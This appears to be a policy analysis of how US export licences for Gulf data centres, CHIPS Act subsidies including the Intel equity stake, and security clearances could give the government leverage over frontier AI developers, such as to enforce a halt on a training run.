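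In return, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large as its own, and to tighten its protections against chips being diverted to other countries. American companies were to operate the data centres. The press reported at the time that the UAE could get up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

The licences came slowly and in much smaller numbers. Microsoft said in November 2025 that Commerce had let it send the UAE the equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, in addition to 21,500 the Biden administration had allowed. Microsoft was sending far fewer chips than that figure because they were newer and much more powerful. Commerce reportedly held back other licences until the UAE had made firm plans for its American investments. Later in November, Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company,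 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each if they met its security and reporting requirements.

These plans would need far more than 35,000 chips. In its latest order, Humain is installing about 6,000 chips of the same generation using 14 megawatts of capacity, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). That is 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 82 megawatts, while the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi could support about 430,000 chips.

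| Project | Planned power | Chips approved in 2025 | Chips wanted | Permission in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 1 GW at first, 5 GW in all | 35,000 for G42 | About 430,000 for the first phase (estimate) | G42 exempt until 6 April 2027; OpenAI and Oracle exempt with no end date |
| Microsoft in the UAE | 200 MW more, announced in 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Not public | Exempt with no end date |
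| Humain | 1.7 GW targeted in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 | 35,000 | 400,000 over four years | A licence that BIS can revoke |
| xAI with Humain | 500 MW | No separate figure announced | Not public | Licence needed |

#### A list for the UAE, a licence for Saudi Arabia

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes close American allies. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, and a July article in National Law Review (2026) corrected some press reports that the UAE no longer needed licences. BIS then exempted the UAE's government agencies and certain companies by name. Eight of these companies are American (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), and Anthropic is not among them.

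The July rule sets no limit on how many chips a listed company can receive. A company that wants to join the list applies to the commerce secretary, who has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense Department, which reviews ordinary licences, has no stated role.

G42 and its computing arm, Core42, are on the list only until 6 April 2027. To stay on it, they must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again. The rule doesn't define a US company, which gives BIS room to decide next spring how much they must change to qualify. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring G42.

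Saudi Arabia has no such list. Humain depends on a licence that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park warns that the licence "may be ephemeral". She attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and partly to compliance, since BIS keeps an export control officer there.

American companies want Saudi capacity anyway. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain has reserved 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. After the 2025 approval, the head of Luma AI, a Californian video start-up that planned to use Humain's chips, said that "the biggest uncertainty that was there is gone" (Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). That looks premature, because Humain has since ordered about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips. BIS counts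 the allowance of 35,000 chips in GB300 equivalents, and the new chips are much more powerful, so this order alone might use it up.

#### The Iran war

The Iran war damaged Gulf data centres but also helped the UAE get better access to chips. In March 2026, attacks hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its zones there. Iran also struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, claiming the site had provided intelligence to the US military. When BIS upgraded the UAE in July, it cited the country's "key role" in the American campaign.

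Developers are still building in the Middle East, which has about 1 gigawatt of data centres, another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Park thinks a site's exposure to attack is a fair subject for debate when officials decide who gets chips. If BIS wanted a pretext for delaying a licence, the risk of attack would be hard to disprove.

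### Selling permission to Nvidia and AMD

The Trump administration has asked chip companies for a share of their revenue in return for export licences, which are supposed to depend on the risk of the shipment. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed for China to stay within earlier limits, now needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In August Trump said Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences. He had first asked for 20 percent. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. In December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

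BIS changed its licensing policy to match. Its rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) moved chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Some of the conditions concern security. The Chinese buyer must keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and sales of a product in China and Macau may not exceed half of its American sales. The money came through a separate 25 percent tariff, which applies because the chips must enter the United States for testing before they go to China.

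The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. Collecting a charge on chip exports as an import tariff may avoid both prohibitions, though a court could still judge the charge by its effect. The companies best placed to sue also want the licences, so they may be reluctant to bring a case.

Officials defended the H20 deal by arguing that the chip was no longer among Nvidia's best and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Even if the sale did little harm and the government might as well profit from it, payment is a poor condition for a licence, because it cannot make a dangerous chip safer and a harmless chip should not need a licence. The deal also showed other companies that a licence can come with conditions unrelated to the shipment, such as a share of revenue.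 Officials could use the same power to ask a company to stop a training run.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but for years they could apparently rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, BIS put an interim final rule into force to stop this. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says BIS relied on the 2018 Act to issue the rule without asking for comments first. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

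#### The control on data centres

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, "significant" computing to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so it can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai. The rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains a model for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

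"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for a similar figure of about 750. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 of them reach the threshold, and they would use less than 1 megawatt.

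That limit is low. At 40 percent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered Biden's reporting rule. BIS is therefore restricting far more than frontier training, perhaps because many smaller rentals could otherwise add up to a large one.

BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between them. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers would exceed it. If a site refuses to give its supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. BIS excludes systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

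Data centres that already provided this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS has not explained what will happen to a site that has applied but is still waiting for a decision on that date.

BIS also claims that some of this was already illegal. Its 2023 rule prohibited sending chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now applies those words to data centres where a Chinese company is the main remote user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as the discovery of a rule that nobody had noticed. The objection is fair because the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing and BIS had spent 2025 removing other limits on it. But the claim gives BIS leverage over operators that took Chinese customers in good faith.

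#### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to leak from there. It exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier reports each month on what it sent and to whom. Saudi Arabia does not get this exemption, which has an odd result:

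| Who receives the chips | In the UAE | In Saudi Arabia | In Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI or Microsoft | No licence | Licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Anthropic | Licence, with approval presumed | Licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| G42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Licence | Licence |

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and would have limited how many chips most of them could buy. For a country in the middle tier, such as the UAE, the standard limit was the computing power of about 50,000 H100s over three years. G42's 35,000 GB300s alone would have exceeded that. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changes little for chips. It also removes a standing control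 on model weights, so any restrictions on them are more likely to come through one-off letters like the one Anthropic received.

#### What changes in the Gulf

The November rule keeps the list of UAE companies that do not have to apply for a licence. Other UAE companies still have to apply, and BIS presumes it will approve them. BIS was already enforcing a licence requirement in the UAE before the rule, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes it as new. Saudi Arabia's Humain still needs its licence, and American tenants in both countries can continue as before.

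The control on customers is new, and it applies even to companies on the UAE list. If G42 rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its supplier would need a licence to send it more chips, even though G42 can otherwise receive them without one. G42 has already divested from Huawei, but Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Gulf funds still invest in China. Gulf operators will have to choose their customers more carefully and show their suppliers that they have done so.

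### Chips that have already arrived

If BIS revokes a licence, it stops later shipments but does not bring back chips already in Abu Dhabi, and it cannot turn those chips off remotely. They remain under US export law whoever owns them. G42 would need authority to sell its servers to an unlisted company, even one in the same city, and moving them to Riyadh would count as a new export.

A change of use can also require permission. If a site in the UAE installs 2,000 H100s for a hospital network and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the rental counts as a transfer that needs BIS's approval under the November rule. The owner needs approval even if it had no part in the original shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers of this requirement.

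Repairs also give the government leverage. A supplier can generally replace a broken part one for one without a new licence, but a November article in National Law Review (2026) notes that such exceptions do not apply under the new data-centre control unless BIS allows them. The regulations also forbid anyone to service, finance or use a controlled item that they know is involved in a violation. If BIS is right about the 2023 rule, Nvidia may have to refuse to repair some chips it sold years ago.

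This would take a long time to stop a data centre. If 1 percent of its chips failed each month and nobody replaced them, 94 percent would still work after six months, and many training runs take less time than that.

### Using chip licences to enforce a halt order

Suppose a developer is training a model on 300,000 chips in Texas and expects another 100,000 in Abu Dhabi next year. If the government orders it to stop training and it refuses, BIS can withhold the export licence for the Abu Dhabi chips, but that would not interrupt the run in Texas.

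The developer would notice the effect in its next training run. If that run needs 30 million chip-days, it would take 75 days on 400,000 chips and 100 days on 300,000. BIS would then have delayed a future model by 25 days, and the developer may avoid even that by renting more capacity at home. Nvidia could sell the undelivered chips to an American data centre, possibly one used by the same developer.

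The loss would hurt other companies sooner. Nvidia can sell a popular chip elsewhere, but it can lose billions on one made for a single market, as it did with the H20. G42 or Humain would be left with an expensive building without computers, and Dechert warns that lenders' collateral could lose value. None of these parties can stop the run in Texas, but they could press the developer to give in.

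BIS could target a single company by removing OpenAI or xAI from the UAE list, again without asking for comments first. The company would keep its installed chips but would need a licence for more. The government has fought Anthropic harder than any other developer but has the least leverage of this kind over it, because Anthropic is not on the list.

If BIS suddenly withdrew one developer's access, it would hurt the government too. The government has spent more than a year presenting the UAE as a trusted partner, and it wants foreign countries to build on American technology instead of China's. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is a "genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. Democratic lawmakers have already asked whether an Emirati investment of $500 million in the Trump family's crypto company influenced the chip approvals,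 and they would have reason to question a sudden withdrawal as well.

Trump has also made the licensing threat less useful. In November 2026 he said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, though TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that he had not discussed the idea with his officials. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts the region's planned projects at $153 billion. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that the uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an edge. The tax threat makes future Gulf capacity less valuable to an American developer. A developer that expects to lose the Abu Dhabi site whatever it does gains little there by obeying a halt order.

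## CHIPS Act money and the government's stake in Intel

The government helps pay for chip factories and decides where finished chips may go. Intel won more of the CHIPS Act's roughly $52 billion than any other company. In August 2025 the Trump administration used money it still owed Intel to take a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel signed four days after a Commerce Department lawyer made the offer.

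### How an award works

A company that wins a CHIPS award signs a funding agreement with Commerce and starts spending its own money on a plant. Commerce pays most of the award later, in instalments, as the company reaches milestones such as finishing construction or meeting a production target. Intel's main award, signed in November 2024, was worth up to $7.865 billion, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. By March 2025 Commerce had paid about $2.2 billion of it.

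Some conditions outlast the payments. For ten years, a recipient may not substantially expand its chipmaking in China or a few other countries, with exceptions for older types of chip. It also may not do joint research with certain foreign companies or license sensitive technology to them. If the recipient breaks these rules, the Commerce Department can demand the money back.

Officials' leverage over a company comes mostly from the part of its award they have not yet paid. They can withhold an instalment by delaying a decision or finding that the company missed a milestone. To recover money already paid, they must show that the company broke a condition of the award, and a condition about factories in China is little help in a dispute about something else. Their leverage therefore shrinks as the company meets its milestones and is paid. They still had strong leverage over Intel in early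 2025, because Commerce had yet to pay about 72 percent of the main award.

### Two weeks in August

The new administration held back the rest of Intel's money while it sought different terms, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Intel was in no position to wait, having lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and another $3.7 billion in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

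On 7 August Trump called Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "highly conflicted" and demanded that he resign (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation*). Tan had invested in many Chinese companies. Four days later, Tan met Trump in the Oval Office and persuaded him to drop the demand. Trump said afterwards that he had suggested Intel give the United States 10 percent of the company, and that Tan had replied, "I would consider that" (Hindustan Times, *Inside Intel’s Tricky Dance With Trump*).

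On 18 August Dave Shapiro, the top lawyer in Commerce's CHIPS office, called Intel's chief financial officer. He warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to board documents described in The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda*. Shapiro acknowledged that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged the directors to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The board found the terms unattractive, according to the minutes, but approved them two days after it reportedly first heard of the demand.

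These documents became public through a lawsuit by Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who calls the deal extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment. The board may have improved the details, but the final stake was almost exactly the size Trump says he asked for on 11 August.

### What Intel gave and received

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the company's official notice to investors, puts the total at $8,869.8 million for up to 433,323,000 shares. The deal had two parts:

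- Commerce paid the remaining $5,695 million of the main award at closing, on 27 August, and received 274,583,000 shares at $20.74 each.
- Intel put another 158,740,000 shares in escrow, to go to Commerce at $20 each as Intel receives $3,174.8 million under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government.

The average price is $20.47 a share ($8,869.8 million / 433.323 million shares), less than the $23 a share that the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to pay earlier that week. At $23, Intel could have raised the same sum by selling about 386 million shares, if it had found enough buyers.

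Trump said the United States "paid nothing" for shares worth about $11 billion, while Intel described an $8.9 billion investment. Both accounts are incomplete. The government had already promised the money, but most of it depended on conditions Intel might not have met. The deal made the money certain and delivered it sooner, when Intel badly needed cash.

Commerce has no board seat and must generally vote as Intel's directors recommend, but it can vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It also received a warrant to buy 240,516,150 more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51 percent. The warrant expires in August 2030.

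Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the conditions Commerce dropped in return. They are surprisingly broad, as the comparison shows:

| | Before the deal | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid part of the main award | $5.7 billion | Nothing |
| Unpaid Secure Enclave money covered by the deal | $3.2 billion | At most $2.7 billion |
| Construction and production milestones for the main award | Yes | Dropped |
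| Government share of the projects' free cash flow above set levels | Yes | Dropped |
| Limits on foreign expansion, with possible repayment | Yes | Yes |
| Government shares | None | 433 million, nearly a third of them in escrow |

### A weaker hold at a higher share price

The deal used up most of the government's financial leverage over Intel. Commerce could no longer threaten to withhold the $5.7 billion once it had paid it, and it had also given up the milestones.

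Withholding the remaining Secure Enclave money is a weaker threat than it looks. According to Kasanmascheff, Intel released about 24 million shares from escrow in the nine months to 26 September 2026, so at most 135 million were left. If Commerce never pays for those, it eventually gets half of them for nothing and Intel cancels the other half.

Let n be the number of shares in escrow and P the share price in dollars. If Commerce withholds the money, Intel loses 20n dollars in cash but avoids handing over shares worth nP/2. Its other shareholders are worse off only if

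20n > nP/2, or P < 40.

Intel closed at $62.54 on 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). At that price, Intel would lose up to $2.7 billion in cash but keep shares worth $4.2 billion, so its other shareholders would be about $1.5 billion better off. This estimate excludes the cost of any Secure Enclave work Intel had to finish unpaid and the harm to its relationship with the Pentagon.

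Intel also needs the money less than it did. It raised $23 billion in a public share offering in the third quarter of 2026 (Intel 2026), more than twice what the government had agreed to pay.

The shareholding gives Commerce some new influence over Intel. If Intel sold most of its foundry business, Commerce could use the warrant to buy shares below their market value, at the other shareholders' expense. At the 1 December share price, the discount would total about $10.2 billion. Commerce has also been free to sell its shares in large public offerings since 27 August 2026, and the threat of a sudden sale could push the share price down.

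But Commerce would be hurting its own investment, because each $1 fall in Intel's share price cuts the value of the government's holding, including the escrowed shares, by $433 million. Officials may be less concerned about such a loss than a private investor would be, because the stake does not appear in any federal budget document, according to a Fortune investigation summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*. Still, the administration boasts about its profit on Intel, which gives it a reason to protect that profit.

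### The arguments over equity

Commerce Secretary Lutnick made the simplest case for the stake when he said, "We should get an equity stake for our money" (Fortune (2025)). If taxpayers help rescue a company, they should share in its recovery. So far the results support him. The government's shares were worth $27.1 billion on 1 December, about three times what it had agreed to pay for them. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips (2026)) reports that they had been worth about $61 billion in June and $24 billion in early November. The government's best-known earlier stake, in General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, lost about $10 billion.

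Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, called Intel a very special case because of the size of its CHIPS awards, but expected more deals as a step towards a national investment fund. He denied that the government was picking winners (Reporter.gr's *Χάσετ*). There is also a security argument for the stake, since Intel is one of the few American companies that can manufacture advanced chips, and private investors alone may not pay for enough domestic production.

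However, Intel's original CHIPS Act award already entitled taxpayers to part of the profits from successful projects. Commerce exchanged that right for shares, which have been a profitable investment. As part of the deal, it dropped the milestones meant to ensure that Intel built the factories, which were the purpose of the subsidy. The shares can rise because Intel sells more processors, even if it delays a plant in Ohio.

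The government's stake in Intel also creates conflicts of interest. The government regulates, funds and buys from Intel, and could favour it over a competitor with a better product. Accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets, and no one had alleged insider trading when Fortune reported the purchases. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute calls the Intel deal "straight-up coercion" and worries that companies will make decisions to please politicians (The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*).

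Commerce's legal authority is also uncertain. The department relies on wording in the CHIPS Act that lets the secretary enter agreements on terms he "considers appropriate". Paisner argues that this wording does not allow it to demand shares for money already promised. He sued in Delaware more than six months after the deal, and Intel and Commerce have both asked the court to dismiss the case. Intel had the most direct reason to challenge the demand in August 2025, but it defended the deal after signing.

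By mid-2026 Commerce also held stakes in GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, and in quantum-computing companies including PsiQuantum and Diraq, according to The Cable. Fortune counted 17 Commerce holdings across all industries.

### The other large awards

TSMC, Samsung and Micron signed their main awards in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The table covers only grants, not loans.

| Company | Main grant, up to | Paid | What changed |
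|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | At least $1.5 billion by January 2025 | Promised another $100 billion of US investment in March 2025 without a larger grant |
| Micron | $6.165 billion | Unclear | Expanded its US plans in June 2025 and won up to $275 million more for a Virginia plant |
| Samsung | $4.745 billion | Unclear | Commerce reduced a proposed $6.4 billion before signing, after Samsung scaled back its Texas project |

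Companies often report incentives from several governments together, which makes it hard to tell how much Micron and Samsung have received.

In 2025 Lutnick presented TSMC's larger investment as proof that his department was getting better value from the awards. Officials considered taking shares in other recipients, but reportedly decided not to do so with companies that were expanding in the United States, including TSMC and Micron. TSMC executives had reportedly discussed returning their subsidy if the government asked for equity. Intel's finances made it much harder for Tan to return Intel's subsidy.

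### From a subsidised factory to a training run

No frontier developer appears to hold a CHIPS award. The manufacturing awards went to companies that make chips, or the materials and equipment for them. No frontier developer was among the winners the Biden administration announced or in the later equity deals that The Cable lists. A developer that built its own chip factory could apply for an award.

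The government would therefore have to press a developer through its suppliers. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, largely to Nvidia's designs. Cloud companies such as Oracle and Microsoft buy the finished chips and rent computing power to developers. Suppose the Commerce Department told TSMC that it would receive no more CHIPS money until OpenAI obeyed a halt order.

TSMC usually cannot tell which of Nvidia's chips will end up with OpenAI, so to be sure of cutting OpenAI off, it would have to stop supplying Nvidia altogether. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $122 billion. If a fifth of that came from Nvidia, TSMC would lose about $24 billion a year in sales. The unpaid grants it would be protecting are worth at most $5.1 billion, less than three months of those sales, so TSMC would do better to give up the subsidy.

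TSMC can also claim a federal tax credit for its American plants. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025, so it is worth $17.5 billion on $50 billion of eligible spending, far more than the grant. Officials have much less discretion over a tax credit set by statute than over a grant, so they would find it hard to withhold the credit over a dispute with one of TSMC's customers.

Nvidia could target a developer more precisely because it knows its main customers. It has no CHIPS award to lose, but officials can influence it in other ways, including through export licences. In November 2026 Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after its board had forced him out. Trump had publicly urged the board to rehire him, and Nvidia said that senior officials had reassured it about national security. If the government can influence who runs Nvidia without owning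 a stake in it, Nvidia might also agree to a request to stop supplying a defiant developer.

Intel would be a less useful intermediary. It sells processors that work alongside AI chips in data centres, but cloud companies can buy similar ones from AMD. The voting agreement also does not let Commerce tell Intel whom to serve.

A subsidy threat is most plausible against a chip designed for a single developer. OpenAI has been developing one with Broadcom, reportedly for TSMC to manufacture. TSMC could refuse to make that chip and still supply Nvidia, so it would lose much less business than if it cut off Nvidia too. OpenAI would lose future supplies of the chip but could continue a training run on the chips already installed in its data centres.

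## Security clearances for companies

A frontier developer that wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance, which covers the whole company rather than a building, despite the name. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants these clearances for the Defense Department and more than 30 other agencies.

### How a company gets a clearance and loses it

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, because the company needs access to classified information for a contract or a bid. The rules are in 32 CFR part 117, and eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (2026) lists what DCSA examines. The company must exist under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of "integrity and lawful conduct" in its business. DCSA must also be satisfied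 that foreign interests do not have too much power over the company and that it does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

Three officials need personal clearances at the same level as the company's: the senior management official (often the chief executive), the facility security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats. All three must normally be US citizens. DCSA can require clearances for other executives and directors, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information.

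DCSA can suspend a facility clearance, which the rules call invalidation, or end it:

| | Grounds in the rules | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidation | None specified | No new classified contracts; existing work continues only if the customer agency agrees |
| Revocation | The company cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the security rules | Access ends, and the company returns or disposes of its classified material |
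| Administrative termination | The company no longer needs access | The same as revocation |

Invalidation is the easiest option for officials to use. The section that allows it does not require a hearing, a notice period or a finding of misconduct.

### Clearances for people and approvals for software

An employee who handles classified information needs a personal clearance, and their employer needs a facility clearance. The company needs separate approvals to connect its software to a government network.

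| Approval | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | The company | DCSA, for most contractors |
| Personal clearance | One employee | DCSA, for most contractors' staff |
| FedRAMP authorization | A cloud service holding unclassified federal data | A programme run by the General Services Administration, working with agencies |
| Defense Department provisional authorization | A cloud service for military data, at a set level of sensitivity | The Defense Information Systems Agency |
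| Authority to operate | A particular computer system | An official who accepts the risk of running it |

An agency could download an open model such as Meta's Llama and run it on a secret network without anyone at Meta holding a clearance. If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency suspended a developer's facility clearance, the developer's model could keep running on a classified cloud that another company operates, but the developer's staff could no longer access the model to fix it unless the customer agency agreed.

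### Gulf investors and foreign control

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest could affect its decisions in a way that exposes classified information or disrupts classified work, even if the foreign interest has never used that power. Companies disclose their foreign ties on a standard form, including any foreign holders of 5 percent or more of a class of shares, any foreign citizens on the board, and whether at least 30 percent of revenue comes from foreign customers. A developer that sells worldwide may therefore have something to report even if all its shareholders are American.

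The remedy depends mostly on how much power the investor has:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | Access to classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but cannot appoint a director | The board formally bars the investor from classified information | No special limit |
| Can appoint a director but does not control the company | A security control agreement, which adds cleared American directors to oversee security | No special limit |
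| Controls the company and helps run it | A special security agreement, with stricter oversight | Extra approval for the most sensitive information |
| Owns the company but gives up its votes | A voting trust or proxy agreement, under which cleared Americans vote the shares | No special limit |

The extra approval is a national interest determination, a finding that giving the company access serves the country's interests. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) says that for some categories, such as nuclear weapons data and intelligence from sensitive sources, the agency that controls the information must also agree. *32 CFR p117 National Industrial Security Prog Op Manual NISPOM 2020* (2020) waives the determination for certain companies with owners in listed close allies, which include Britain, Canada and Australia but no Gulf state.

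State-backed Gulf funds own stakes in several frontier developers, but the sizes of most of these stakes are not public. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority have both invested in Anthropic and xAI.

We can roughly estimate one older holding. FTX, a bankrupt crypto exchange, owned about 8 percent of Anthropic and agreed in March 2024 to sell around two-thirds of that for $884 million. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, reportedly took about $500 million of the shares:

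8% × 2/3 × 500/884 ≈ 3%

Anthropic has issued many new shares since then, so the same holding would now be a smaller percentage. At its valuation of almost $2 trillion when it went public, a 5 percent stake would be worth nearly $100 billion. Gulf stakes of this kind, without a board seat, seem to call for a board resolution rather than denial of a clearance.

But DCSA has discretion. It considers whether a foreign government owns any part of a company, and it can look at several investors together. A developer that gave a Gulf fund a board seat in return for more capital would probably need a security control agreement. Officials who wanted a reason to suspend a developer's clearance could also re-examine an old investment. They would have trouble, though, explaining why an Emirati shareholder had become a danger while BIS was exempting Emirati companies from chip licences.

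### SentinelOne and one employee

On 9 April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum against Chris Krebs, a senior executive at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Krebs had run the government's civilian cybersecurity agency during Trump's first term. Trump fired him in 2020 after Krebs refused to endorse the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election, according to Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025).

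The memorandum told agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance and to suspend those of people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether their clearances served the national interest (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025)). Trump presented this as a defence of free speech. He condemned earlier officials for "coercive threats against the private sector" and accused Krebs of suppressing conservative views (White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*). The accusations concerned Krebs's time in government, not SentinelOne's handling of secrets.

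According to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*, SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate with the review. It did not expect a material effect on its business. Its shares reportedly fell about 7 percent the next day, but the Nasdaq Composite also fell more than 4 percent, so perhaps only 3 percentage points of the drop were related to the memorandum. Krebs resigned a week after Trump signed it, saying he needed to fight outside the company.

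The direct loss was small, but the same method could do more damage to a company with more classified work. If the president suspended the clearances of everyone at such a company, its security officer and insider-threat official would lose theirs too. The rules let a company temporarily exclude its chief executive from classified information, but not those two officials. The company would then no longer qualify for its facility clearance, even though nobody had found fault with its security.

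The company also has little control over whether this happens. On the same day, Trump suspended clearances at the University of Pennsylvania because of its ties to Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who had criticised him (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025)). Other companies could most easily protect themselves by not hiring the president's critics. Reuters found that the rest of the cybersecurity industry had mostly gone quiet, possibly out of similar caution.

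### Nine law firms settled and four sued

In March and April 2025, Trump also issued executive orders against law firms that had worked on cases he resented or had employed people who investigated him. The orders suspended their lawyers' clearances and restricted their access to federal buildings and officials. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. For a firm with many corporate clients, that requirement could cost far more than losing clearances.

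Nine law firms made deals with Trump. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) puts their promises at a total of $940 million in free legal services. Four other firms sued, and all won in the trial courts.

| Firms | How many | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Weiss, which settled after receiving an order | 1 | Trump withdrew the order |
| Firms that settled before receiving one, including Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins | 8 | No order issued |
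| Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, which sued | 4 | Judges ruled the orders unconstitutional |

The threat of an order was more effective than the orders, since four of the five firms that received one went to court, while eight others paid to avoid one. But this count may exaggerate how often threats work, because it would miss any firm that quietly refused to negotiate and never received an order.

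The firms' business probably affected their choices. Large corporate practices depend on clients who need government approvals and can move to another firm. Susman Godfrey is smaller and earns its money from lawsuits. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* describes small firms as less fearful of retribution and increasingly prominent in cases against the administration. An AI company waiting for export licences is more like the large firms, and may settle even if its lawyers expect to win.

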